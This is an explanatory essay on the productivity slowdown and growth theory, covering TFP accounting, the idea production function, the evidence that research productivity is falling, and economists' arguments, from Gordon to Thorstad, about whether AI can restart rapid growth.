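# The productivity slowdown as evidence for and against AI-driven economic acceleration

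## The productivity slowdown and how economists model new ideas

The productivity slowdown is the fall in the growth of output per hour worked that began in the United States and other rich countries around 1970. American output per hour grew by about 3.2% a year between 1948 and 1973, and by about 1.5% a year over the next two decades. Computers and the internet brought faster growth from the mid-1990s to about 2004, but then growth slowed again.

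Growth has slowed even though research effort has risen sharply, which is puzzling if growth should rise in proportion to research. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950, and nearly a million by 1987. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, an essay on the history of growth theory, recounts that the economist Charles Jones pointed to these counts in 1995. The magazine Asterisk reports an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that research effort has grown about twentyfold since the 1930s.

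People who try to forecast the effects of AI draw opposite lessons from this. Some conclude that useful ideas have become so hard to find that technological progress will stay slow even with AI. Others conclude that growth depends on the number of researchers and that the world is running short of them, in which case software that can do research could restart rapid growth. Some economists think research is going reasonably well and blame the markets that turn inventions into output. Most of the argument uses a few quantities and one equation.

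### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) by dividing an index of inflation-adjusted output by an index of the hours everyone works, including the self-employed and unpaid family members. On its own, this measure is a poor guide to technology because it can rise without any new invention. For example, a farm that buys a second tractor of the same old model will get more out of each hour of work.

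Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to strip out the extra tractors. It is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. The method goes back to Robert Solow in the 1950s, and Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023), in *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, use a refined version of his identity as the definition of TFP growth:

growth of output per hour = (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour) + (labour's share × growth of labour quality) + growth of TFP

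Labour quality means things like education and experience. Everything on the left and in the brackets comes from data, and TFP is whatever remains. Solow applied an early version to the United States for 1909–49 and attributed 87.5% of the rise in output per worker to this remainder and 12.5% to capital. This surprised economists, who had thought growth came from accumulating capital.

Economists usually measure technology by TFP, but TFP is a remainder, so it also reflects other things. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) lists efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources alongside technological change. Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, graduated third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952, but her only private-sector job offer was as a legal secretary. Wasting talent in this way lowers TFP even when the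 economy has just as many ideas. Jones (2023), in the lecture slides *How I Work and Other Random Points*, attributes 0.3 percentage points of the 1.3% annual growth in American TFP since the 1950s to better use of talent and other resources.

### How large the slowdown is

Federal Reserve figures split the growth of American output per hour as follows, in percentage points a year.

| Source of growth | 1948–73 | 1974–95 | 1996–2003 | 2004–16 |
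|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 2.08 | 0.53 | 1.80 | 0.50 |
| More capital per hour | 0.94 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 0.55 |
| Labour quality | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Total: output per hour | 3.21 | 1.50 | 3.25 | 1.30 |

Output per hour doubles in 22 years if it grows 3.2% a year, but takes 47 years at 1.5%. Slower TFP growth accounts for about nine tenths of the slowdown after 1973 and two thirds of the one after 2003. Weaker investment accounts for nearly all the rest of the later slowdown. In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, Li (2026) reports that output per hour grew 1.5% a year and TFP 0.5% from 2005 to 2022. Li finds that growth has picked up since 2023, to 2.5% for output per hour and 0.7% for TFP, but that the pickup owes more to investment and harder use of existing capacity than to TFP.

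How large the slowdown looks depends heavily on the starting point. In the Federal Reserve's longer series, output per hour grew 1.7% a year in 1890–1918, 2.7% in the 1920s and 1.8% in 1930–47, so the post-war boom looks unusual and the years after 1973 look fairly ordinary. The slowdown in labour productivity also nearly vanishes when growth is averaged over longer periods. The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025) puts labour productivity growth at 2.2% a year for 1950–99 and 2.0% for 2000–24, though TFP growth still falls from 1.4% to 0.9%. Even ordinary growth is puzzling, however, when the research effort behind it has multiplied.

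Other rich countries show the more recent slowdown too. *Why is productivity slowing down?* (Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues, 2022) compares roughly the decade before 2005 with the decade after it. Labour productivity growth fell from 2.2% to 0.5% a year in Britain, from 1.7% to 0.7% in France, from 1.9% to 0.9% in Germany and from 1.7% to 0.9% in Japan. It also slowed over a similar period in almost all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The earlier history differs from that of the United States, since productivity in Europe and Japan was still growing fairly fast in the 1980s, perhaps because they were catching up.

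The productivity slowdown began too early for the 2008 financial crisis to have caused it. Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, found that American productivity growth had slowed before the recession, mostly in industries that make information technology or use it heavily. Goldin and colleagues estimate that mismeasurement explains only 0.21 percentage points of an American slowdown of 1.61 points.

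Goldin and colleagues attribute 44% of the American slowdown to slower growth in capital per worker, while Fernald and colleagues give capital essentially no independent role. Much of this disagreement comes from how they account for capital. When technology improves slowly, firms have less reason to buy equipment, so weak TFP growth also reduces investment. Fernald and colleagues allow for this by measuring capital relative to output, and on that measure capital did not fall short after 2007. Their approach seems better for studying causes, and it leaves weak TFP growth as the thing to explain.

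### Two meanings of stagnation

An economy can grow slowly because its capacity to produce grows slowly, with few new techniques or few new workers. It can also grow slowly because households and firms don't spend enough to buy all it could produce. The Congressional Research Service gives the textbook view that swings in spending drive growth in the short run, while labour, capital and innovation determine it in the long run. Alvin Hansen in the 1930s and Lawrence Summers more recently argued that a shortage of spending can last for many years, which is what "secular stagnation" strictly means.

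People often use the phrase for any long spell of slow growth, which confuses arguments about AI. A machine that invents things adds to capacity, but it doesn't directly help a country whose factories are half idle for lack of customers. Idle factories can also make technology look worse than it is, because the same machines produce less. The San Francisco Fed's TFP series, which Li uses, therefore corrects for how intensively firms use their plant and workers.

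### Why ideas differ from machines

Suppose an economy's output is

Y = A · K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. If K and L both double, output doubles: a second identical car factory with a second identical staff makes as many cars as the original. If only the machines double, output rises by just 26%, because each worker now has more machines than he can make good use of. Doubling output per worker through machines alone would take eight times as many of them. Machines also wear out, and at some point the extra output goes entirely on repairs and replacements. So Solow concluded that capital cannot keep output per worker growing for ever, and that only a rising A can. He had no account of why A rises. In his model it simply does.

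Paul Romer supplied one in 1990, in work that later won him a Nobel prize. He distinguished two properties of goods that earlier writers had treated as one. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with a loaf of bread. It is excludable if the owner can keep others from using it. Ideas are nonrival by nature, since any number of people can use the same chemical formula at once. But a patent can make an idea partly excludable, which is why a firm might pay to develop one.

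A second car factory needs its own machines and workers, but it can use the blueprints of the first. Doubling K and L already doubles output with A unchanged, so doubling A as well quadruples it. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. In Jones's example, one more computer makes one worker more productive, so a million workers need a million computers, but one new idea can help all of them. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which a growing population does not dilute the way it dilutes land or machinery. This makes sustained growth possible, but people have to keep adding to the stock.

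### The idea production function

How fast the stock grows is the business of the idea production function:

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology already reached, which in practice usually means TFP.
- S is research effort, the effective number of researchers. Economists usually calculate it as research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker.
- α is a constant that sets the scale.
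- λ (lambda) governs how much extra effort adds when everyone works at the same time. At 1, twice the researchers get twice as much done. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) governs how steeply research gets harder as technology advances. At zero it does not get harder at all.

Some papers write the equation with φ (phi), which is 1 − β.

The definition of S matters because research spending has hardly grown as a share of the American economy. According to Federal Reserve figures, business and government together spent 2.4% of GDP on research in 1970 and 2.5% in 2015. Research effort still rose because GDP grew much faster than the wage of a skilled worker.

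Romer's version amounts to β = 0 and λ = 1. He chose it largely for convenience and wrote that unbounded exponential growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". Jones objected in 1995 that, under this version, a fivefold rise in researchers should have produced a fivefold rise in the growth rate. No such rise had occurred, so he let the exponent vary.

There are decent reasons to expect β to be positive. A new invention is worth something only if it beats the best existing one, and the best existing one keeps improving. Researchers must also study for longer to reach the frontier, and specialise more narrowly when they get there. On the other hand, old ideas help to produce new ones, as computers do in research. β is the net result of these forces, and the theory doesn't determine its size or even its sign.

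A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose λ = 1, α = 0.02, and A and S both start at 1, so technology initially grows by 2% a year. Now suppose technology doubles.

With β = 0, the same researchers still deliver 2% a year. Twenty times as many would deliver 40%.

With β = 3, A^(−β) falls to 1/8 when technology doubles, so the same researchers deliver growth of only 0.25% a year. Getting back to 2% takes eight times as many researchers, and after another doubling it takes 64 times as many as at the start. Technology that grows by 2% a year doubles every 35 years, so research effort has to multiply by eight every 35 years, or grow by about 6% a year, to keep the growth rate constant. If researchers also duplicate each other's work, with λ = 0.5, the first doubling already requires 64 times as many researchers instead of eight.

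The returns to research, r = λ/β, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If β = 3 and λ = 1, r is one third, so doubling cumulative effort makes technology about 26% better. Jones assumes the same value of r when he accounts for American growth.

When β is positive, technology can still grow at a steady rate as long as research effort keeps growing fast enough. A fixed number of researchers cannot sustain steady growth.

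### Exponential and explosive growth

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes as long as the last. In explosive growth, the rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The table shows how many years each doubling of technology takes when research effort stays constant and growth starts at 2% a year. In the last column, β is −1, so the growth rate doubles whenever technology does.

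| Doubling | β = 3 (slowing) | β = 0 (exponential) | β = −1 (explosive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 117 | 35 | 25 |
| Second | 933 | 35 | 12.5 |
| Third | 7,467 | 35 | 6.3 |
| Fourth | 59,733 | 35 | 3.1 |

The entries in the last column keep halving, so even infinitely many of them add up to only 50 years. In the model, technology therefore becomes infinite in year 50. This can't happen in a real economy, so in practice "explosive" growth means very fast growth that lasts until some limit slows it.

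This has some precedent, because growth has sped up over the very long run. Romer showed this with a simple calculation. If income per person was $40,000 in the year 2000 and had grown by 2% a year for the previous thousand years, it would have been a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000. Nobody could have lived on that, so growth must once have been far slower.

The acceleration can also come from a loop in which technology increases research effort, even if β is not negative. For most of history, better techniques fed more people, and more people had more ideas, or in Jones's words, "People produce ideas and Ideas produce people". Models of this loop, such as Michael Kremer's from 1993, fit the historical record fairly well until about the 1960s and then fail, because by then richer societies were having fewer children. The case for explosive growth from AI depends on closing the loop again,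 with output paying for computers that do the research that used to need more people.

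## The measurements behind "ideas are getting harder to find"

Jones objected to Romer's model in 1995 because American growth had not risen along with the number of researchers. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* quotes the writer Scott Alexander's calculation of how far off the model was. Growth was about 2% a year in 1930 and the number of researchers has risen 25-fold since, so under the model the economy should be growing by about 50% a year. Someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned about $50 million in 2018.

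Jones's figures covered the whole economy, however, and this gave defenders of Romer's approach a way out. If a larger economy spreads its researchers over more products, as Peter Howitt and others argued in the late 1990s, then research on any single product could be as productive as ever. Jones gives this argument as his reason for going back to measure research product by product. He did so with three co-authors, and most later arguments about the slowdown start from the result, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

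### Counting researchers and ideas

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort that goes into it. If Romer's growth model is right, this ratio stays constant.

They calculate research effort by dividing spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. Clancy gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the evidence for the OECD. If a scientist's salary rises from $20,000 in 1950 to $80,000 in 2000, and an industry's research budget rises from $20 million to $80 million, the effective number of researchers is 1,000 in both years. This is true even if the industry employs only 500 scientists and spends the other half of its budget on equipment, because the full budget could have hired 1,000.

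Dividing by wages makes the test fairer to Romer. Suppose the salaries in the example are already adjusted for consumer prices. If economists made only that adjustment to the budget, research would seem to quadruple and its productivity to fall sharply, even though the industry could hire no more people than before.

Measuring output is harder. The authors needed technologies with a long record of performance and a matching record of research spending, which few have. In slides for an earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2018) list some cases they gave up on, including the price of light, the efficiency of solar panels, the speed of aircraft and the cost of reading a genome. They could find no figures for the research in any of these cases. The paper therefore covers only cases with good data, which may not be typical.

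### The chip calculation

The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That growth rate, 35% a year compounded continuously, held from 1971 to 2014.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" bases its measure of research effort on spending by Intel, Fairchild, Texas Instruments, Motorola and more than 25 other firms. Many of these firms also make other things, so the paper counts each firm's spending in proportion to the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. Research effort, calculated as this spending divided by the wage, was slightly more than 18 times as high in 2014 as in 1971.

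If research effort in 1971 is set at 1, research productivity was 35 ÷ 1 = 35 that year and 35 ÷ 18, or about 1.9, in 2014. It fell 18-fold in 43 years, or 6.8% a year. Because productivity halved about every ten years, the industry had to double its research effort every decade to keep Moore's law going.

The measured fall in chip research productivity depends a good deal on which spending is counted. A narrow definition of chip research gives an 8-fold fall and a broad one gives 26-fold. Intel's own spending gives 347-fold, but that figure means little because Intel was a tiny young company in 1971. Clancy also reports an objection from Kressel, another contributor to the OECD volume, that engineers have increasingly worked on goals other than fitting more transistors on a chip, such as saving energy. Kressel thinks overall progress in chips remains robust. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to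 Find?" partly answers this objection by repeating the exercise with the semiconductor industry's TFP, which should pick up some of those other improvements. Research productivity still fell by a factor of between 5 and 11.

The calculation also assumes that λ is 1, meaning no work is duplicated. Bloom and colleagues admit that economists have not agreed on a value. If λ were 0.75, an 18-fold rise in effort would count as a rise of less than 9-fold, and the measured fall in research productivity would shrink to match. The doubling time for effort would stay the same, because chip makers doubled their effort about every ten years and got steady growth in return, whatever share of the work was duplicated.

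### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

The table gives the authors' results for other fields. Where research productivity fell by more than effort rose, growth slowed as well.

| Field | Measure of progress | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn seed, 1969–2010 | Yield per acre | 23-fold | 52-fold |
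| Soybean seed, 1969–2010 | Yield per acre | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Wheat seed, 1969–2010 | Yield per acre | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton seed, 1969–2010 | Yield per acre | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| New drugs, since 1970 | Approvals of new molecules | 15-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease | Years of life saved, per clinical trial | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Listed firms, over three decades | Growth of sales | 4-fold | 9-fold |
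| American economy, 1930s–2000s | TFP growth | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The crop figures count only research to improve the plants. Broader figures that add research on herbicides and pesticides show effort on corn rising about 5-fold and research productivity falling 12-fold. For cotton, they show research productivity rising by about two thirds, so cotton is an exception, but only under the broader definition of research.

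In medicine, the size of the decline depends on how effort is counted. For all cancers together, years of life saved fell about 5-fold per clinical trial but only 1.2-fold per scientific paper on cancer, because the number of trials grew much faster than the number of papers. Neither is a good measure of effort, since a trial can cost a few thousand dollars or hundreds of millions. The drug counts are also flawed because they give a minor variant of an old medicine as much weight as a breakthrough.

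The firm data cover American companies listed on the stock market since 1980. Only 3% of them had roughly constant research productivity. *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) applied the same analysis to firms in China and Germany and also found a decline. Even so, the firm data are probably the weakest part of the evidence. Clancy points out that much besides research affects a firm's profits, such as entering a larger market. Young companies also tend to grow faster than mature ones, so sales growth would slow in a group of ageing firms even if their research were as productive as ever.

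"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort across the whole economy by investment in "intellectual property products", a category in the national accounts that includes research and software. Effort rose 4.3% a year and research productivity fell 5.1% a year. At that rate of decline, effort has to double about every 13 years to keep growth steady. It doubled about every 16 years, and growth gradually slowed.

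### Why chips have the mildest β

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, by 6.8% a year against 5.1%. But chips have by far the lowest β of the fields for which "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates one, so the faster fall does not mean that ideas about chips are running out faster.

β describes how much harder research gets *for a given advance in technology*. With λ at 1, it is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips this is 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.2. For the economy, where technology grew by a little over 1.6% a year, it is about 3.1. The 2018 slides also give 1.1 for listed firms and 4.8 for crop seeds.

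Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three million-fold, while research became 18 times harder. In the economy as a whole, TFP rose only a bit more than threefold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research became 41 times harder. Each doubling of the transistor count therefore raised the research effort needed for the next doubling by about 15%, compared with a more than eightfold increase for each doubling of TFP.

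Chip research got harder quickly because the industry went through so many doublings so fast. It could move that fast because its research effort grew by nearly 7% a year for four decades and each doubling took only slightly more research than the last.

### Growth rates or absolute gains

The commonest objection to these results is about the definition of progress. Clancy illustrates it with corn. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. That looks like steady progress from a steady effort. But yields were about 100 bushels at the start and 150 at the end, so the growth rate slipped from 1.5% to 1.0% a year, and by the definition Bloom and colleagues use, research productivity fell by a third. (Clancy calls this a simplification. Their count of research on corn seed alone rose steeply over a similar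 period.)

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, asks why constant exponential growth should be the benchmark. The authors answer partly that they have to choose some benchmark. Nobody can observe an idea directly, so they define one as a proportional improvement in productivity, which they call just a normalisation. Clancy adds that the choice comes from growth theory, in which steady percentage growth in income per person requires steady percentage growth in technology.

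The equation shows how much is at stake. Multiplying both sides of the idea production function by A gives the absolute gain in technology each year:

absolute gain = α · S^λ · A^(1−β)

If β is exactly 1, A drops out, and the same number of researchers adds the same amount every year, as in Clancy's example. People who prefer absolute gains are in effect saying that ideas get harder to find only when β is above 1, whereas Bloom and colleagues say they do whenever β is above 0.

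For the economy as a whole, research productivity fell by either standard, since 3.1 is well above both thresholds. Percentage growth per researcher fell 41-fold while technology rose about 3.3-fold, so even the absolute gain per researcher fell about 12-fold. Research productivity for seeds also fell by both standards. For listed firms, at 1.1, the absolute gain per researcher was close to constant.

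The result for chips is completely different. If progress means transistors added, the average researcher in 2014 achieved well over 100,000 times as much as one in 1971. This seems a poor measure for chips, because it would show research productivity rising enormously in almost any technology with a long run of doublings. But it does show that the paper's most famous example is also the one that depends most on how progress is defined.

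The medical results don't depend on it in the same way, because drugs and years of life are absolute quantities. If a constant number of researchers had produced a constant flow of new drugs, research productivity would have counted as constant.

The dispute about the slowdown is about percentage growth, so growth rates are the right measure for it. If an economy adds the same amount each year, its growth rate falls towards zero. "Ideas are getting harder to find" describes the same numbers more loosely, and it has probably caused some of the confusion.

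A related complaint, which Clancy attributes to Guzey and Rischel, is that studying one technology at a time misses the progress that comes from replacing one technology with another, as the car replaced the horse. Research on each technology could become less productive while research as a whole stayed productive by moving on to new ones. But years of life saved include the gains from antibiotics, chemotherapy and later treatments, and each year saved still takes more clinical trials than it used to. Firms can also move into new technologies, and TFP covers all of them. The broad measures show the decline at least as clearly as the narrow ones.

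### Whether researchers have become less able

The number of researchers could also mislead if their average ability has changed. A country that trains several times as many scientists presumably has to recruit some who are less able. Average output per researcher would then fall even if ideas were as easy to find as before.

In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The share of the labour force doing research roughly tripled over the same period.

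Ability doesn't appear in any census, so they infer it from pay. Their model assumes that people decide whether to go to college and whether to do research based on what each choice offers them. The estimates of ability then come mainly from two patterns in the data. First, pay among researchers and other graduates has become more unequal since 1960, as one would expect if colleges had started to admit people from further down the range of ability. Second, people who leave research for other jobs earn less than the researchers who stay. If those who switch were nearly indifferent between the two careers, the last people to enter research must be less able than the average researcher.

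Most of the estimated fall comes from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who go into research has shrunk, which slightly raised the average.

Ekerdt and Wu (2026) add some direct evidence in a supplement. They compare two groups of Americans whom the government began surveying in 1979 and 1997. Test scores among those who became scientists and engineers were lower and more spread out in the later group, with no such change among other workers. Among inventors who received patents in the same year, those who started in the 2010s received over 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu say this could reflect less experience, particularly if newcomers now need longer to master their field.

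In 2018, Bloom and colleagues offered a partial answer to this kind of objection. They argued that research spending already accounts for talent, because a weaker researcher costs less and so counts for less. To get the effective number of researchers, they divide spending by the average pay of male graduates. This accounts for talent only if that wage tracks the price of a fixed amount of ability. If the average graduate has also become less able, the wage has grown more slowly than that price, and the calculation overstates growth in the effective number of researchers. Ekerdt and Wu trace most of the decline in researchers' ability to college expansion, so the correction would miss most of it.

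Adjusting for ability lowers the estimate of β. Suppose the number of researchers rises fivefold and their average ability halves while technology grows at a steady rate. Effective research effort then rises only 2.5-fold, and the estimate of β is over 40% lower than it would be without the adjustment. When Ekerdt and Wu make the adjustment with their own data, the standard model predicts long-run growth 1.85 times as high, or about half a percentage point more each year. They call the fall in ability transitional because it should stop once the share of people doing research stops rising.

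The estimate depends on a particular model of how people choose careers and on pay, which is only a rough guide to scientific talent. Even if the estimate is right, allowing for researchers' ability removes only half of the measured fall in research productivity in the newest version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, which uses data up to 2021.

### More effort for each point of growth

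One result that still looks solid after all these corrections is that, in most of the fields measured, a percentage point of growth takes far more research effort now than it did in the mid-twentieth century. Errors in the growth figures are very unlikely to overturn this. For research productivity to have stayed constant since the 1930s, true TFP growth would have had to rise 23-fold, to tens of percent a year, which is far more than the mismeasurement Goldin and colleagues estimate.

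Why it takes more effort is much less clear. The essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the economy to a car that burns more and more fuel for the same acceleration. The engine may be at fault, or the road may have become steeper or rougher. In the equations, research produces ideas and ideas raise output, and either step could have become less effective. If regulation or timid management kept firms from using good inventions, TFP would grow slowly and research would look unproductive. Bloom and colleagues would record this as a high β, because they hold everything else in the equations fixed. Teresa Fort and co-authors measure research output by patents instead of TFP, and find that output per researcher has risen.

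The 2018 slides list several such possibilities, including heavier regulation and "defensive" research that protects a firm's position without improving its products. Clancy adds others: companies have withdrawn from basic science, scientists are older, and universities reward citations more than they used to. Any of these would lower research productivity even if ideas were no harder to find.

The competing explanations lead to different forecasts. If each advance makes the next one harder, as the equation with a constant β assumes, research productivity will keep falling for as long as technology improves. If firms and universities have become worse at producing or using ideas, we can infer little about future declines from the past one, and better institutions might restore some of the lost productivity.

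## The view that the slowdown points to slow progress ahead

The economist Robert Gordon used the history of particular inventions to forecast slow American growth several years before Bloom and colleagues published their measurements. Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, points out that there was almost no growth before 1750 and suggests that the rapid progress since then could be "a unique episode in human history", whereas growth theory since Solow has mostly assumed that growth continues forever.

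### Inventions that could happen only once

Gordon attributes most of America's fast growth to inventions made between 1870 and 1900, among them electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and indoor toilets. These took decades to spread and led to others, such as air conditioning and aeroplanes. He ranks them above the earlier inventions of steam and the railways, and above the later ones of computers and mobile phones. In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, Gordon (2014) calculates that output per hour grew 2.36% a year in the eight decades before 1972 and 1.59% a year in the four decades after, despite the brief revival that computers brought.

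Much of the gain from the older inventions came from changes that a country can make only once, such as the move of most of its population from farms to cities. Piped water ended the need to carry tons of water home each year, work that had mostly fallen to women. Central heating and air conditioning keep a house at the same temperature all year, which leaves little to improve. Gordon (2018), in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, describes travel speeding up from "the hoof and sail of 1820" to the Boeing 707 of 1958. Airliners have hardly become faster since.

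Gordon likes to ask audiences to choose between two options. They can keep everything invented before 2002, including a Windows 98 laptop, running water and indoor toilets, or they can keep what came later, such as the iPhone and Facebook, and give up running water and toilets. According to the Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers*, audiences "guffaw" because the answer is so obvious. The choice isn't quite fair, since few single decades of inventions would win against one of the most valuable ever made. But it does show that counting new inventions is a poor way to measure their worth.

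Gordon doesn't claim that everything important has already been invented. Productivity grew more slowly between 2006 and 2016 than in any earlier decade on record, even though the number of American patents issued rose 28%. Part of Gordon's explanation, which he takes from what was then a draft paper by Bloom and colleagues, is that an idea with a large effect now takes far more research. He adds that computers transformed offices but did much less for factories, building sites, schools and hospitals.

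The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks technology could change life as much in the foreseeable future as it has since the American Civil War. Gordon calculates that fitting that much change into the next 50 years would require output per hour to grow by about 6% a year, compared with about 2% a year over the past 150 years. He considers 6% plainly unrealistic, but people who expect explosive growth from AI disagree.

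### Gordon's headwinds and forecasts

Gordon's best-known forecast is that disposable income for the bottom 99% of Americans would grow by only 0.2% a year for 25 to 40 years after 2007, whereas income per person had grown by 2.0% a year over the previous century. Most of the deductions he makes to get from 2.0% to 0.2% are unrelated to invention.

| What grows | Reason for the step down | Forecast, % a year |
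|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | | 1.3 |
| Output per person | People work fewer hours as baby boomers retire and others leave the labour force | 0.9 |
| Income per person, bottom 99% | Inequality keeps rising | 0.4 |
| Disposable income per person, bottom 99% | Public debt forces taxes up or benefits down | 0.2 |

Gordon calls these forces headwinds. Another headwind is that educational attainment has levelled off. It used to raise productivity as more people finished school and college. The levelling off already lowers the figure in the top row.

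Small differences in growth rates matter over 70 years. At 2% a year, output per person would rise from about $49,000 in 2007 to $200,000 in 2077, but at 0.9% it would reach only about $92,000.

Only the 1.3% figure depends on technology. Gordon assumes that innovation will continue at its pace since 1972, because "that slowdown already occurred four decades ago". His forecast therefore doesn't require technology to slow further, but it would fail if technology sped up.

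Gordon's forecast of 1.3% a year did well for a while. Li puts productivity growth from 2005 to 2022 at 1.5% a year. *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (Kishor, 2026) reports that the median professional forecaster in 2023 also expected 1.3% a year over the next decade. By early 2026, after several years of faster growth, the median had risen to 1.8%. The faster growth counts against Gordon's forecast, though it isn't yet much evidence about AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

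Gordon's view of AI has changed little. In 2018 he argued that AI had been replacing workers such as travel agents for two decades without any jump in productivity, and that it would go on doing so "in a steady, evolutionary way". He described a game called "find the robot", in which he looked for robots in shops, hotels and hospitals and never saw one. "It's not going to be a revolution," he said of AI in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). He doubts that AI can do enough of the economy's tasks to cause a productivity boom, and he has bet Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford that there won't be one. He also said he would be happy if AI surprised him.

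Other economists have moved towards Gordon's position. In 2018 Gordon mocked a forecast by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of how many American jobs automation could replace. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), Frey now argues that the United States would be lucky if AI matched even the short boom that computers brought. He thinks the technology is powerful but creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided.

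### Cowen's low-hanging fruit

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made a more hopeful version of the argument in his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation*. He wrote that America had grown quickly by picking low-hanging fruit: free land, the great inventions, and clever children who had never had much schooling. Most of this was gone by the 1970s, he argued. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* notes that Cowen, unlike Gordon, treats stagnation as a phase. According to the subtitle of Cowen's book, America "will (eventually) feel better".

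In his post *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen estimates that AI will add only about half a percentage point a year to growth, a figure he calls "very much a guess". One of his reasons is that growth in North America has rarely strayed far from 2% a year, despite enormous changes in technology, and nobody can fully explain why. He gave the same figure in a January 2026 interview. According to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), he argued that roughly half the economy, including government, universities and health care, resists change.

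An extra half point of annual growth would make Americans about 16% richer after 30 years than they would otherwise be. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that also forecasts only a modest addition to growth in the medium term.

Cowen is cautious because hospitals and universities may be slow to take up new tools. If they are, AI could speed up research a great deal and still add little to GDP for years. This argument has little to do with ideas getting harder to find.

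### Sources of growth that run out

Gordon and Cowen both say that America has used up some of its sources of growth. Charles Jones quantifies this in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022) by dividing the growth of American output per person since the 1950s, about 2% a year, as follows.

| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
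| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| Growing population | 0.3 |

Every source of growth above the bottom row has a limit. People can't spend their whole lives in school, and an economy that has stopped wasting talent can't grow further by reducing that waste. The shares of people who work and who do research can't pass 100%, though the research share is still far below that and could rise for a long time.

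Of the sources of past growth, only population growth could continue indefinitely. The others, which accounted for more than four fifths of past growth, must stop at some point. Jones assumes that the returns to research are one third, so 1% annual growth in research effort supports about 0.3% annual growth in technology. If the population kept growing at about 1% a year and everything else levelled off, income per person would eventually grow by only 0.3% a year.

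The accounts don't show when each source of growth will run out, so this isn't a forecast that growth will soon fall to 0.3%. Jones also names factors that could raise growth, including the automation of research by AI and the many talented people in China and India who could still become researchers.

The population may not keep growing, either. American women were having about 1.8 children each in 2015, according to Gordon, below the 2.1 needed to keep the population steady without immigration. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones finds that if the population shrinks for good, growth falls toward zero as technology approaches a fixed level.

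This follows from the idea production function, which implies that A^β increases each year by β · α · S^λ, an amount that depends only on the number of researchers. In the earlier example, β = 3, λ = 1 and technology initially grows by 2% a year, so A³ begins at 1 and increases by 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 in the first year. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, each increase is 1% smaller than the last, and the increases sum to 0.06 ÷ 0.01 = 6. A³ therefore never exceeds 7, and technology never exceeds about 1.91 times its starting level.

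With a constant number of researchers, by contrast, A³ would keep rising by 0.06 every year without limit. The end of growth doesn't depend on ideas getting harder to find. With β = 0, technology still stops growing at about 7.4 times its starting level.

### The case against an AI takeoff

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, uses the same evidence against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and the remaining fish are warier and live deeper.

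His main example is the 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research. He also cites drug research, where American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He says a small decline in research productivity might not matter much for modest progress, but it would compound over the many rounds of self-improvement that a singularity requires.

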